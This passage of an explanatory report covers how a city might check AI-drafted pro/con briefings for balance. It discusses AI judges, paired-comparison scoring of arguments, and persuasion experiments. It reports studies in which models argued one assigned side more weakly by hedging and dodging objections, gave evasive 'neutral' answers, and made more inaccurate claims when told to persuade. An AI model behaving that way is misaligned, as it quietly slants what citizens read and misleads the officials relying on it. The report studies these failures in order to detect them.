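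The researchers did not check the judges' even-handedness grades against human readers. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Because most pairs are even-handed, the judges would often agree by chance. If each judge passed 90% of pairs at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Anthropic's actual figure was 0.55. Two Claude judges agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.76, but models from one company may share the same blind spots.

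Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes where the two companies' models disagreed. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed. In some of these, one answer sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the task, for example by observing that the issue is complex. In others, both answers were useful but one was clearly more persuasive or better supported. The city's staff are looking for the same fault, a column that is polite and relevant but weaker than the one beside it, and a judge like GPT-5 could miss it.

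### Making the grading rules explicit

A judge told to look for "similarly helpful" answers has to decide whether a difference in persuasiveness counts. Goldfarb and colleagues' flowchart leaves less to the judge because it applies different rules to different kinds of request. Each rule comes with examples that pass and fail, and with a concrete check, such as substituting or removing a phrase. One fault it covers is attributing the two sides' claims differently. For example, the congestion briefing might list "Buses would move faster" opposite "Opponents say that shops could lose customers". The staff could move the attribution to the other column and write "Supporters say that buses would move faster". If that makes the supporters' claim sound doubtful, the original wording did the same to the opponents' claim.

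A briefing falls under two of the flowchart's categories because each column argues one side, while the whole document is about what the city should do. A judge that applies only the rule about presenting both sides might praise a column for conceding points to the other side.

Goldfarb and colleagues built an AI judge to apply the flowchart and compared its verdicts on 159 answers with those the experts had agreed on. It scored 0.86 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed cases and has a maximum of 1. It scored 0.79 when it had to identify which way a failing answer leaned.

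Goldfarb and colleagues also tested whether a capable model could do without the experts' rules, though only for grading sources. With the rules, a judge built on Claude Code reached a kappa of 0.79 with the experts on which sources were bad. Claude Code working from rules it had written itself reached 0.03, hardly better than chance, and OpenAI's Codex reached 0.30. The gap might be smaller for neutrality, where the experts agree less with each other. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have set different standards. Written rules are useful to a city because opponents of the charge can read them and object before anyone grades the text.

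### From a model's score to a finished briefing

A model with a high average score can still fail on individual proposals. Mythos 5.1 was uneven on 1.7% of pairs. If the pros and cons in a 60-proposal briefing like Pennsylvania's failed at that rate, one proposal would be uneven on average, and there would be a 64% chance of at least one. At the 14.5% rate that Amayuelas and colleagues found, about nine proposals would be uneven. These figures are only illustrations, because a briefing is not a random sample of test questions, and a local proposal may be harder for a model than a familiar national one.

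The score also doesn't reflect anything staff later do to the text. Anthropic's test grades one answer to one short request, but a city's draft may go through a dozen requests, a round of simplification and several edits by hand. According to the organisers, the errors in the Pennsylvania briefing entered during editing, so no score for the original model could have revealed them.

The staff can use the same kind of judge on the finished columns, without naming the model that wrote them. They would ask it which case is better supported and more persuasive, and require it to quote the sentences that support its answer. They should then repeat the request with the columns reversed, because a judge may favour whichever text it reads first. Using a second judge from another company would show whether the verdict depends on which judge is used.

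If the judges keep preferring the supporters' column, a person has to decide whether the opponents' column loses because of its wording or its evidence, and rewrite it only if the wording is the problem. The staff would have to repeat the check on the Spanish version, with a Spanish speaker reading the sentences that the judges quote.

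## Readers' judgements of which side has the stronger arguments

Residents may disagree with an AI judge about which side of a briefing has the stronger arguments. The city can check by asking a sample of residents to score each argument. A low score may mean that an argument's supporters could have made it better. The city can also use the scores together to estimate how much stronger one side's case is than the other's.

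### Rating one argument at a time

The simplest method is to show people one argument and ask whether it is any good. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, did this at IBM with 30,497 short arguments on 71 topics. Ten people judged each argument by saying whether they would recommend that a friend use it as it stood in a speech on that side, whatever their own opinion. They answered yes or no rather than giving marks out of ten, because some people mark more generously than others. The score was the share of yes answers, with more weight given to people who tended to agree with the other raters.

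The raters often disagreed about the quality of an argument. Their average agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.12, compared with 0.83 on which side an argument supported. When the researchers split the ten answers into two groups of five, the two groups' scores correlated at 0.42. Ten readers would therefore be too few to rank the eight arguments in the congestion briefing.

Single ratings contain some information. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, an earlier IBM paper by Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), found that these ratings were consistent with people's choices between pairs of arguments. Gretz and colleagues found the same when two scores were far apart. But they paired only arguments on the same side of a topic, to keep raters' opinions out of the comparison, whereas the city needs to compare arguments on opposite sides.

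### Choosing between two arguments

If readers choose the stronger of two arguments, it no longer matters how generously each reader marks. The Bradley-Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1952, turns many such choices into a strength score for each argument. If two arguments have scores a and b, the chance that a reader chooses the first is:

P(a beats b) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

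The difference a − b is the natural logarithm of the odds that the reader chooses the first argument, so equal scores give a 50% chance. Suppose residents choose "buses would move faster" over "shops could lose customers" 60% of the time. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41, so the argument about buses scores 0.41 higher. With 100 independent choices, the 95% confidence interval for this difference would run from about 0 to 0.8, so the two arguments could be equally strong. With 400 choices, it would run from about 0.2 to 0.6.

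Only the differences between scores mean anything, so analysts often set the average score to zero. Readers do not have to compare every possible pair, because the model accounts for the strength of each argument's opponents. If readers may also call a pair equal, the simplest solution is to count a tie as one win for each argument, as *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* does (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026).

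### Combining eight scores into one

The congestion briefing has four arguments on each side, which makes 16 pairs of one pro and one con argument. Suppose 200 residents each judge four of these pairs, and the 800 choices give the following invented scores:

| Arguments for | Score | Arguments against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster buses and traffic | 0.45 | Larger share of low incomes | 0.20 |
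| Cleaner air | 0.25 | Lost customers | 0.04 |
| Money for public transport | 0.10 | Night workers without a bus | −0.20 |
| Drivers pay for delay | −0.20 | Traffic just outside the zone | −0.64 |
| **Average** | **0.15** | **Average** | **−0.15** |

The strength asymmetry is 0.30, calculated as the average for the pro case minus the average for the con case. Readers would choose a typical argument for the charge over a typical argument against it about 57% of the time.

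If all 800 choices were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.16 to 0.44. But a resident who dislikes the charge may choose the opponents' argument all four times, so four answers from one person provide less information than four from different people. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would widen to about 0.1 to 0.5. The staff can estimate the interval by drawing 200 residents at random from their own sample, allowing repeats, and recalculating the asymmetry. They repeat this a thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

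Averaging can make a briefing look more balanced when a weak argument is deleted. If the staff deleted the argument about traffic outside the zone, the con average would rise to 0.01 and the asymmetry would fall to 0.14, even though the opponents' case would be no stronger. Some readers may also judge a case by its best argument rather than the average of all its arguments. The staff should therefore ask another group to compare the two columns as wholes.

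### A test on British policies

Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021), in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, used paired choices on a much larger scale. They prepared 28 arguments on each of 12 British policy issues, including a sugar tax and a third runway at Heathrow. For each issue, they wrote one argument for and one against in each of 14 styles, such as appeals to expert authority, metaphors and personal attacks. They adapted the arguments from speeches in Parliament where they could.

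In June 2019 the polling firm YouGov showed 3,317 people one pair of arguments on each of four issues and asked which was more persuasive. Half of the pairs had one argument from each side, and the rest had two arguments from the same side. People said the two arguments were about equally persuasive 28% of the time.

Appeals to authority did best on average, while metaphors and personal attacks did worst. But strength varied more among arguments of the same style than between styles. Some comparisons with other countries, for example, were among the strongest arguments and others were among the weakest. So an organiser can't tell how strong a case is from the kinds of argument in it. Blumenau and Lauderdale also checked seven features of the texts, including readability, emotional language and use of numbers, and only length had a clear effect. Longer arguments did somewhat better, so the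 extra words in the congestion briefing's con column may be helping the opponents a little.

People's reports of what persuades them can be wrong, so Blumenau and Lauderdale tested the scores on 6,600 new people in February 2020. Each person read a paragraph for a policy and a paragraph against it, one built from its side's strongest arguments and the other from its side's weakest. Support was higher on all 12 issues when the paragraph for the policy was the strong one, although some of the differences could have been due to chance. The average difference was about 7 percentage points, and the largest was 19, on the sugar tax. The differences were larger on issues where the scores had predicted a larger gap. Judged strength therefore helps predict measured changes of opinion, at least when researchers make the gap in strength as wide as they can.

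When Blumenau and Lauderdale predicted those gaps, they left out each side's overall advantage on an issue, because it partly reflects how many readers already agree with that side. This suited their purpose of comparing arguments, but the city can't do the same because it is trying to measure that overall advantage.

### Readers prefer arguments for their own view

People tend to find arguments for their own side stronger, which is the main threat to this method. If 70% of the sample supports the congestion charge, readers may rate the case for it as stronger even if both cases are equally good. In the British study, the scores from Conservative and Labour voters had a correlation of only 0.46, compared with 0.88 for men and women and 0.94 for people with and without degrees. Some of the difference between the parties' voters probably came from the policies they favoured.

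Surveys by the Program for Public Consultation give a more direct view, because respondents rate arguments on both sides of real proposals. The table shows the percentage who found the arguments for and against each proposal at least somewhat convincing. The food-stamp figures come from the *Survey on Medicaid, SNAP Benefits and EITC* (2025). The figures on the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and polices competition, come from the *Survey of Americans on Independent Agencies and Executive Power* (2025). The last row averages three arguments on each side from the *Survey on Democracy* (2026). Each survey had about 1,200 respondents.

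| Proposal | Everyone, for / against | Republicans, for / against | Democrats, for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop people buying junk food with food stamps | 72 / 68 | 78 / 64 | 69 / 74 |
| Increase food-stamp benefits (the opposing argument was for cutting them) | 83 / 54 | 79 / 67 | 89 / 43 |
| Put the Federal Trade Commission under presidential control | 63 / 76 | 80 / 70 | 47 / 83 |
| Consult representative samples of citizens on issues before Congress | 80 / 55 | 82 / 63 | 82 / 51 |

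On junk food, the national figures for the two sides are nearly equal, but only because Republicans and Democrats preferred opposite sides. On food-stamp benefits, both parties found the argument for an increase more convincing, so a different mix of parties in the sample would change the size of the gap but not its direction. The figures for the Federal Trade Commission depend much more on who answers, because Democrats preferred the case against presidential control by 36 points, while Republicans preferred the case for it by 10.

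Readers could rate both sides as convincing, and many did. Even within one party, a higher rating for one side's case does not necessarily mean majority support for that side. Republicans rated the case for presidential control higher but then split almost evenly on the proposal itself, 49% to 50%.

Readers can also prefer the same side when the proposal is reversed. Voice of the People's *Low Income Assistance* describes a survey with one pair of arguments about reducing spending on Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and another about increasing it. The argument against a reduction convinced 81% of respondents, and the argument for it convinced 55%. The argument for an increase convinced 82%, and the argument against it convinced 56%. A general preference for arguments in favour of a proposal cannot explain these results, because more respondents were convinced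 by the argument against a reduction than by the argument for it.

### Allowing for readers' opinions

The city should ask residents whether they support the charge before they read anything, since the briefing may change their answer. It can then give supporters and opponents equal weight, however many of each are in the sample. If the asymmetry is 0.9 among supporters and −0.3 among opponents, the average is 0.3 in favour of the pro case.

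This average is correct only if both groups exaggerate the strength of their own case by the same amount. If each exaggerates by 0.6, the true asymmetry is 0.3, but if supporters exaggerate by 0.8 and opponents by 0.4, it is only 0.1. The staff cannot tell which is right from the readers' choices alone. Campaigners who have argued about the charge for years may exaggerate more than residents who mildly favour it, so the staff should at least compare how strongly the two groups hold their views.

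Another option is to publish supporters' and opponents' scores separately. If both groups prefer the same case, as Republicans and Democrats did on food-stamp benefits, the result doesn't depend on how the staff weight the groups. This requires weaker assumptions than averaging, though both groups could still share a bias, such as a liking for familiar arguments. If the groups disagree, separate scores show the disagreement but don't settle whether the briefing is balanced.

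The staff could also rely on undecided residents. This assumes that undecided people judge arguments as everyone else would if they had no side to defend, but they may be undecided because they care less about the charge, know less about traffic or never drive into the centre. Political independents are a poor substitute, because someone can belong to no party and still have firm views on a proposal. In the 2026 survey, independents found both the case for consulting citizens and the case against it less convincing than members of either party did.

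Comparing arguments on the same side avoids much of this problem. Blumenau and Lauderdale found that scores from same-side pairs correlated at 0.82 with scores from opposite-side pairs, and that people's choices depended more on strength when both arguments were on the same side. Same-side choices can't measure the gap in strength between the two cases, because readers never compare an argument for the charge with one against it. But they can show the staff which of the opponents' arguments most needs improving.

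### Whether AI judges give the same answers as people

Recruiting 200 residents for every draft would be slow, so it would help if a language model could predict their choices. Ocampo and colleagues tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 13,952 pairs of arguments that people had already judged for logic, rhetoric and how well they helped to resolve a disagreement. Each model could choose either argument or call a tie. The best, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, gave the same answer as the human judge 53% of the time. Random answers matched 36% of the time, and always giving people's most common answer matched about 47% of the time. Bradley-Terry scores calculated from the best model's choices correlated at about 0.47 with those calculated from people's choices.

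These results may understate what the models can do, since only one person judged each pair and another might have disagreed. The models were fairly consistent, changing at most 7.75% of their answers over three runs, but two of them tended to choose whichever argument came second, and their scores were almost unrelated to people's.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a better result. An AI judge agreed with the majority of human readers on which argument was more persuasive 72% of the time, while two individual readers agreed with each other 56% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the AI's advantage, because it is easier to agree with a majority than with one individual. It is fairer to compare the AI's 72% with the average share of readers who were in the majority, which was 65%.

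AI judges have done worse at the task closest to measuring how much stronger one side's arguments are than the other's. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models pro and con arguments that an earlier study had classified as strong or weak. The gaps in the models' ratings did not reliably match those classifications. In another experiment, the arguments stayed the same, yet all but three models still varied widely in how they rated one side against the other.

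Emotional wording may also sway an AI judge, as it does people. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025), it raised an argument's ratings more often than it lowered them, both among people and for most of the 11 models. A dramatic sentence about a cleaner stranded after a night shift could therefore make an argument more convincing to people and AI judges without adding a reason.

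Most of the models in these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may predict people's choices better. But supporters and opponents of the charge would give different answers, so even with a perfect model, the city would have to decide whose choices to predict. For now, the city could use an AI judge to pick out weak arguments in early drafts and ask residents about the final draft.

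### Weak writing or weaker reasons

When readers find one side's arguments stronger, their ratings don't show whether staff wrote the other side's case badly or whether that side has worse reasons. For example, staff at the Program for Public Consultation used language models to help write the content of a survey on presidential power. The program's *Public Opposes Expanding Presidential Power to Control Independent Agencies, Block Federal Spending* (2025) reports that they then had the content reviewed for accuracy, balance and the strength of the arguments. The arguments against giving presidents more power still did better.

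Opponents of presidential control of the agencies may have had better reasons, but the drafting could also have helped them. The 50-word opening argument for presidential control makes a general point about carrying out the agenda people voted for. The 76-word reply asks readers to imagine their least favourite president in charge of elections and the stock market. The reply convinced 81% of respondents, compared with 65% for the opening argument. A supporter of presidential control might have chosen an equally vivid example of an agency blocking something voters wanted.

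The 2026 survey asked whether citizens should be consulted in the way the programme consults them. One argument against begins, "Too many Americans are emotional, volatile and not all that smart." It convinced 49% of respondents, the lowest share for any of the six arguments. An opponent could have argued, without insulting respondents, that ordinary people lack the time and expertise to judge complex policies.

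The city can investigate the cause by asking the weaker side's own advocates to rewrite their case within the same word limit. Staff should check their claims against the evidence, since an unsupported warning that half the shops will close would also raise the score. Staff should then randomly assign new readers to judge either the old or the new version, so that a difference between the two groups of readers is not mistaken for an improvement in the text.

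The supporters should get the same chance, because almost any case might improve when a committed person rewrites it. This makes four versions of the briefing. The asymmetries below are invented, and positive numbers favour the charge:

| | Staff's case for | Supporters' case for |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff's case against** | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| **Opponents' case against** | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The gap fell from 0.30 to 0.05 when only the opponents rewrote their case, but it was 0.25 when each side had written its own. This suggests that the staff had written both cases about equally badly. If they had tested only the opponents' rewrite, they would have concluded that they had written the con case worse than the pro case. Uneven drafting would have been the better explanation if the supporters' rewrite had made no difference and the gap had stayed at 0.05.

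The staff would need many readers to tell these possibilities apart. With 800 independent choices for each version, the margin of error on a change in the gap would be about 0.2, so a measured fall of 0.25 could reflect a true fall of only 0.05. They could save money by testing only the staff's version and the one that both sides had rewritten, but they would not know which rewrite had changed the gap.

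If readers still rate one side's arguments as weaker after both sides have rewritten their cases, that side may have weaker reasons. Alternatively, its advocates may write less well, or readers may have already agreed with the other side. The staff can ask a second group of advocates to rewrite the case, then check whether both supporters and opponents still rate it as weaker.

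## Experiments on how briefings and AI-written arguments move opinion

Readers' ratings of an argument's strength may not match how much it changes their minds. Experiments measure that change directly. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different texts, ask everyone the same questions about the policy, and compare the answers. It helps to know first how much reading a briefing affects opinion, because a slanted briefing that changes nobody's mind would do little harm.

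### Reading compared with discussion

The best-known evidence that preparation matters more than talking comes from a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer report that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion. They attribute much of this to "deliberation within", in which people privately weigh what they have learned. But the information phase of a citizens' jury usually involves much more than reading, because jurors also hear witnesses. It also comes first, when jurors have the most left to learn. The study had no control group, and the discussion might have changed attitudes just as much if it had come first.

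*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment on the same question, run during a deliberative poll in New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. The 132 participants considered two local issues: what service the regional airport should offer, and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. Everyone received a briefing on both issues at home. In the first session, half of the small groups discussed the airport and the other half revenue sharing. Everyone then answered questions on both issues before the groups swapped issues.

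People's answers on the issue they had not yet discussed show roughly how far the briefing, the news and conversations at home had moved their opinions. The table shows changes since the first interview, converted to a 100-point scale.

| Change in opinion | People who had discussed the issue | People who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Towards voluntary or state-encouraged revenue sharing, away from local control | 15.7 | −0.6 |
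| Towards voluntary or state-encouraged revenue sharing, away from compulsory sharing | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Towards ending commercial flights, away from expanding them | 8.4 | 4.3 |

Views on local control barely changed among people who had only received the briefing, but moved by almost 16 points among those who had also discussed the issue. The briefing-only group had just 64 members, and the 95% confidence interval for its change runs from about −5 to 4 points, so reading could have had a modest effect in either direction. On the airport, the two groups did not differ significantly. Farrar and colleagues conclude that most of the change on that issue happened before the weekend, but they suspect that conversations with family, friends and colleagues caused much of it. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles about the airport in the previous year and had mentioned revenue sharing only seven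 times.

Some participants may not have read the briefing closely. Participants who had not yet discussed revenue sharing improved by 6 percentage points on two factual questions about it, compared with 40 points for those who had. Everyone in the experiment received a briefing, so the results cannot isolate its effect.

In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of private thought and discussion more cleanly. They randomly assigned several hundred constituents of two US senators to one of three groups. One group discussed immigration reform online. Another worked alone through a questionnaire that made them watch the same videos and confront the same trade-offs. The third had access to the material but could skip it. Working through the material alone had clear benefits over mere access, and discussion had almost double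 the overall effect of working alone. The researchers measured outcomes such as knowledge, satisfaction and whether people said they had changed their minds, so the results do not show how far the material moved anyone for or against a policy.

These experiments show why a trial of a briefing has to specify how people will read it. If the city emails the congestion briefing to residents and surveys them a week later, the result will depend partly on how many opened the email. A trial that keeps readers on the page for a few minutes tests the text itself, but will probably overstate its effect on people who skim it at home.

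None of the researchers in these studies deliberately varied how balanced the information was. Farrar and colleagues list the degree of balance as a question for future research and explain why organisers are reluctant to experiment with it. A deliberative poll is supposed to show what people think under good conditions, so anyone given a worse briefing no longer counts towards that result. Blumenau and Lauderdale came closer when they paired strong paragraphs with weak ones, though not in a deliberation. Their average effect of about 7 percentage points suggests that a lopsided text can move people who read it and answer straight away.

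### Whether AI persuades equally in both directions

If a model's arguments for a policy changed people's views more than its arguments against, a briefing it wrote might favour new policies even if it gave both sides equal space. Chen, Kalla and Le tested this with 6,157 Americans in November 2025 for their paper *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). The two proposals were raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour and letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Some participants watched an unrelated video. The rest had a text conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 or Grok 4, which argued against whatever view the participant already held.

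When Chen and colleagues combined the results for the two proposals and counted how many people changed sides, all four models had larger effects when arguing for the policies than when arguing against them. Claude's effect was 26 percentage points when it argued for a policy and 12 when against. For GPT-5 the figures were 21 and 12, for Gemini 21 and 10, and for Grok 17 and 8.

The results differ greatly between the proposals, but the combined figures don't show this. The table gives the range across the four models, first on the yes-or-no measure and then on the five-point scale that people used to answer.

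| Proposal and measure | Arguing for | Arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| College fees, percentage points | 19 to 31 | 5 to 9 |
| College fees, five-point scale | 0.57 to 0.96 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| Minimum wage, percentage points | 13 to 20 | 10 to 16 |
| Minimum wage, five-point scale | 0.32 to 0.52 | 0.56 to 0.70 |

Nearly all of the asymmetry comes from college fees. On the minimum wage, the gaps in percentage points are small enough to be due to chance. On the five-point scale the direction reverses, and every model moved people further when it argued against the increase. The two measures can give different results because the yes-or-no version counts only people who switch between supporting a policy and not supporting it. Someone who goes from strong to mild agreement has moved on the scale but still counts as a supporter. An organiser should therefore choose the measure before seeing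 the results, and preferably keep the full scale.

Chen and colleagues also warn that only opponents of a policy heard the case for it, and only supporters heard the case against it. Opponents may have been easier to persuade, in which case the models could have argued equally well for both sides. The researchers add that online survey panel members may be unusual, and that the result may not hold for policies other than the two tested. In both, the case for the policy was also the more Democratic position, so the experiment cannot distinguish a political bias from a general advantage for the case in favour.

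Randomly assigning the side each person hears removes the first of these problems. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, used this design in an experiment with 616 people in the UK. Most of them spoke aloud with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after. The researchers told the model to hold one position, told it to hold the other, or gave it no position, and they did not tell it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to the model.

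On a 100-point scale, the model assigned the view that feminism had not gone far enough moved opinion 9.6 points towards that view, compared with the control group. The model assigned the opposite view moved opinion only 3.8 points towards its position. The model with no assigned position still moved people 3.7 points towards "not far enough". The background page of a briefing, which is supposed to take no side, could have a similar effect, though a page cannot respond to its reader as a model can in conversation.

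Frantzi and colleagues then used an AI judge, which they checked against their own coding, to analyze how the model had argued. The model introduced new evidence in 98% of the conversations where it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and in 88% of those where it argued that feminism had gone too far. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it also hedged more and changed the subject about twice as often. If the participant disagreed with that position, the model addressed their reasons 24.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% when it argued the opposite position and the participant disagreed.

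Participants rated the model about equally persuasive whichever position it held, even though one position moved them more than twice as far. This is a reason not to rely only on readers' judgements of how persuasive a text is. But the experiment does not show that the model's training caused the gap. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that good arguments for one position may be scarcer, and that people may feel social pressure to give the more feminist answer. The study covered one topic and one model, so we cannot infer from it which way a briefing on road charges would lean.

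### What makes AI-written arguments persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. Most participants talked with a model that tried to persuade them, but some read a 200-word message instead. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points (41%) more in conversation than with the message, and GPT-4.5 moved it 3.6 points (52%) more. These figures imply that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points.

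The seven-point effect is a useful reference for a short briefing. It was measured in people who read about half a page arguing for one side, with nothing for the other, and answered straight away. A column of the congestion briefing is much shorter and appears beside the opposing case, so its effect would probably be smaller.

The researchers also gave the models different instructions. Telling them to use facts and evidence moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to persuade. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than one point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change.

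Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. An AI fact-checker scored the claims, and its scores agreed fairly closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Newer models may be more accurate, but an official who asks for "a more convincing case against" should still expect extra claims and check each one.

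False claims were probably a by-product of making more claims rather than the reason the text was persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but persuaded people no better. In the 2026 experiments that compared AI with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were associated with changes of opinion about as strongly as accurate ones. Participants' sense that a speaker had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of that speaker's claims that were false.

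An experiment on opinion therefore cannot replace a fact-check, which staff should finish before they spend money on a trial.

The advice to use more facts may not hold for every model. Chen and colleagues gave their models the same instruction to use many facts and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok, but it cut GPT-5's effect on opinion from 20 percentage points to 11. Opinions also changed less when chatbots hedged or admitted trade-offs. This is only a correlation, and a chatbot may hedge more with someone who resists, but it gives the city another reason to compare how cautiously the two columns are worded.

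In the 2025 experiments, most of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o faded within a month, with between 36% and 42% remaining. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their later experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants in a deliberative poll may read the briefing weeks before they give their final answers, so a trial that measures opinions right after reading will tend to overstate the briefing's direct effect. The small-group discussions could strengthen or weaken that effect, by reminding participants of arguments they had forgotten or revealing flaws in arguments that had seemed convincing on paper.

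### Testing each column separately

Before the event, the city could test its two columns on residents who will not take part in the poll. Everyone would first rate the proposal from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour) and read the background page. Staff would then randomly give each person the pro case, the con case or neither, and ask for the rating again. The asymmetry in effect is:

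A = (P − N) − (N − C) = P + C − 2N

P is the average final rating among people who read the pro case, C is the average among those who read the con case, and N is the average among those who read neither. If P is 58, C is 47 and N is 50, the pro case raised support by 8 points and the con case lowered it by 3, so the asymmetry is 5 points in favour of the charge.

Because the formula counts N twice, an error in N shifts the result twice as far as an equal error in P or C. The most efficient split puts half of the readers in the group that reads neither case and a quarter in each of the others. With 800 readers and a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's ratings vary) of 25 points, the 95% interval around an asymmetry of 5 would run from about −2 to 12, so the staff could not rule out equal effects.

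They can narrow the interval by adjusting for each person's first rating. Most of the variation in final ratings exists before anyone reads anything, because some people already like the charge and others hate it. If the correlation between first and final ratings is r, the adjustment leaves 1 − r² of the variance. With r = 0.8, that is 36%, which reduces the effective standard deviation from 25 to 15. The interval then runs from about 1 to 9, so equal effects look unlikely.

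Readers' starting opinions also affect how far an argument moves them. Across the conditions in the 2025 experiments, the models moved people by 9.4 points on average, but by 15.2 among those who had initially disagreed. If most readers already support the charge, the con case could therefore appear as effective as the pro case even if it was weaker. Staff should report supporters' and opponents' results separately, as they should with readers' ratings of strength.

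A fourth group should read both columns, as participants in the poll will. Their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects, because one argument can weaken another. Someone who reads only that buses would move faster may be more impressed than someone who also reads that traffic would move to the surrounding streets. If the staff also want to test the background page, they need a fifth group that reads nothing. Each extra group costs money or leaves fewer people in the others.

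If the asymmetry is large, the staff can ask each side's supporters to rewrite their case, as they would if one case were judged stronger than the other, and then run the comparison again.

### Why no change in opinion does not mean balance

A change of opinion is not in itself a sign of bias, as Stray argued about chatbots. Giving everyone the whole briefing and checking whether average support stays the same would be cheaper, but it could make an accurate briefing look biased. Suppose many residents wrongly believe that disabled drivers would have to pay the charge, and the background page explains that they are exempt. Support might rise by four points because of that one accurate sentence. To keep support unchanged, the briefing would have to leave the sentence out or offset it with something that lowered support.

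A biased briefing can also leave average support unchanged. If the exemption raises support by four points and an exaggerated warning about shops lowers it by four, the two effects cancel out. The average also stays the same if nobody reads the briefing. It can even stay the same despite large shifts in opinion, if supporters become keener and opponents more hostile.

So the useful comparison is with another briefing, not with people's opinions before they read. If a version that both sides have checked raises support by four points and the AI-drafted version does too, the AI has not added a slant that affects average opinion. If the AI version raises support by nine points, the staff need to find out what caused the extra five.

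### Comparing an AI-drafted briefing with a vetted one

The second design does this by randomly giving each reader one complete briefing, either the AI's draft or a version that supporters, opponents and someone who knows the facts have checked. Staff then compare the average ratings.

Anyone comparing an AI-written briefing with a vetted one should decide which effect to isolate. If people wrote the vetted briefing from scratch, a difference could come from who wrote it or from the checking. Comparing the AI's draft with the same draft after reviewers have corrected it would isolate the effect of the checking. To learn whether simplification added a slant, researchers should compare the approved text with the simplified one. In Pennsylvania, this would have meant testing the advisory committee's approved version against the text that participants read.

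An ordinary significance test is unsuitable here because it tests for evidence of a difference, and a small trial will often find none even if a large difference exists. With 20 people reading each version, the test would miss a real gap of 10 points about three-quarters of the time. An organiser could therefore make a pass more likely by recruiting fewer people.

An equivalence test requires the organiser to show that any difference is small. Before the trial, the staff set a margin, here 2 points on the 100-point scale. Afterwards, they calculate the difference between the two averages and its 90% confidence interval. The briefings count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −2 and 2. A 90% interval gives an error rate of 5% because the method combines two tests, one for each end of the margin. Each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a difference exactly at its limit.

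The number of people who must read each version is approximately:

n = 2σ²(1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

Here σ is the standard deviation and m is the margin. The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% error rate and the 1.282 to 80% power, meaning that two briefings with identical effects would pass 80% of the time. They would fail by chance 10% of the time at each end of the margin. With a standard deviation of 25 and a margin of 2, the trial needs 2 × 625 × 8.57 / 4, or about 2,700 people for each version.

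Adjusting for first ratings reduces the number of people needed. If first and later ratings have a correlation of 0.8, 36% of the variance remains, so about 960 people per version are enough, or 1,920 in all. The table shows how the number depends on the correlation and the margin.

| Correlation between first and later ratings | People per version, margin of 2 points | People per version, margin of 5 points |
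|---|---|---|
| First ratings not used | 2,700 | 430 |
| 0.6 | 1,700 | 270 |
| 0.8 | 960 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 510 | 80 |

In Frantzi and colleagues' control group, the correlation between people's first and second answers to the same question was 0.94, but they gave both answers in one sitting and only stated their own views in between. The correlation would be lower if the city used a survey from several weeks earlier, or if the briefing changed some people's minds a lot and others' not at all. A pilot with about a hundred readers would give a better estimate than a guess.

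All of these numbers apply only if the two briefings have exactly the same effect. If the AI's version really moved people one point further, which is within the margin, a trial with 960 readers per version would pass it only about 42% of the time. An organiser who expects a small difference needs a larger sample.

The margin is a judgement about how much slant is tolerable. A two-point margin is less than a third of the effect of the one-sided 200-word messages, but a shift that size could still matter on a proposal that divides the city evenly. Staff should publish the margin and the reason for it before the trial, as with the choice of standard.

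A passing result applies only to the wording that people read. The test would also miss any slant that the two versions share, so it matters who vetted the comparison text.

### What a small consultation can do

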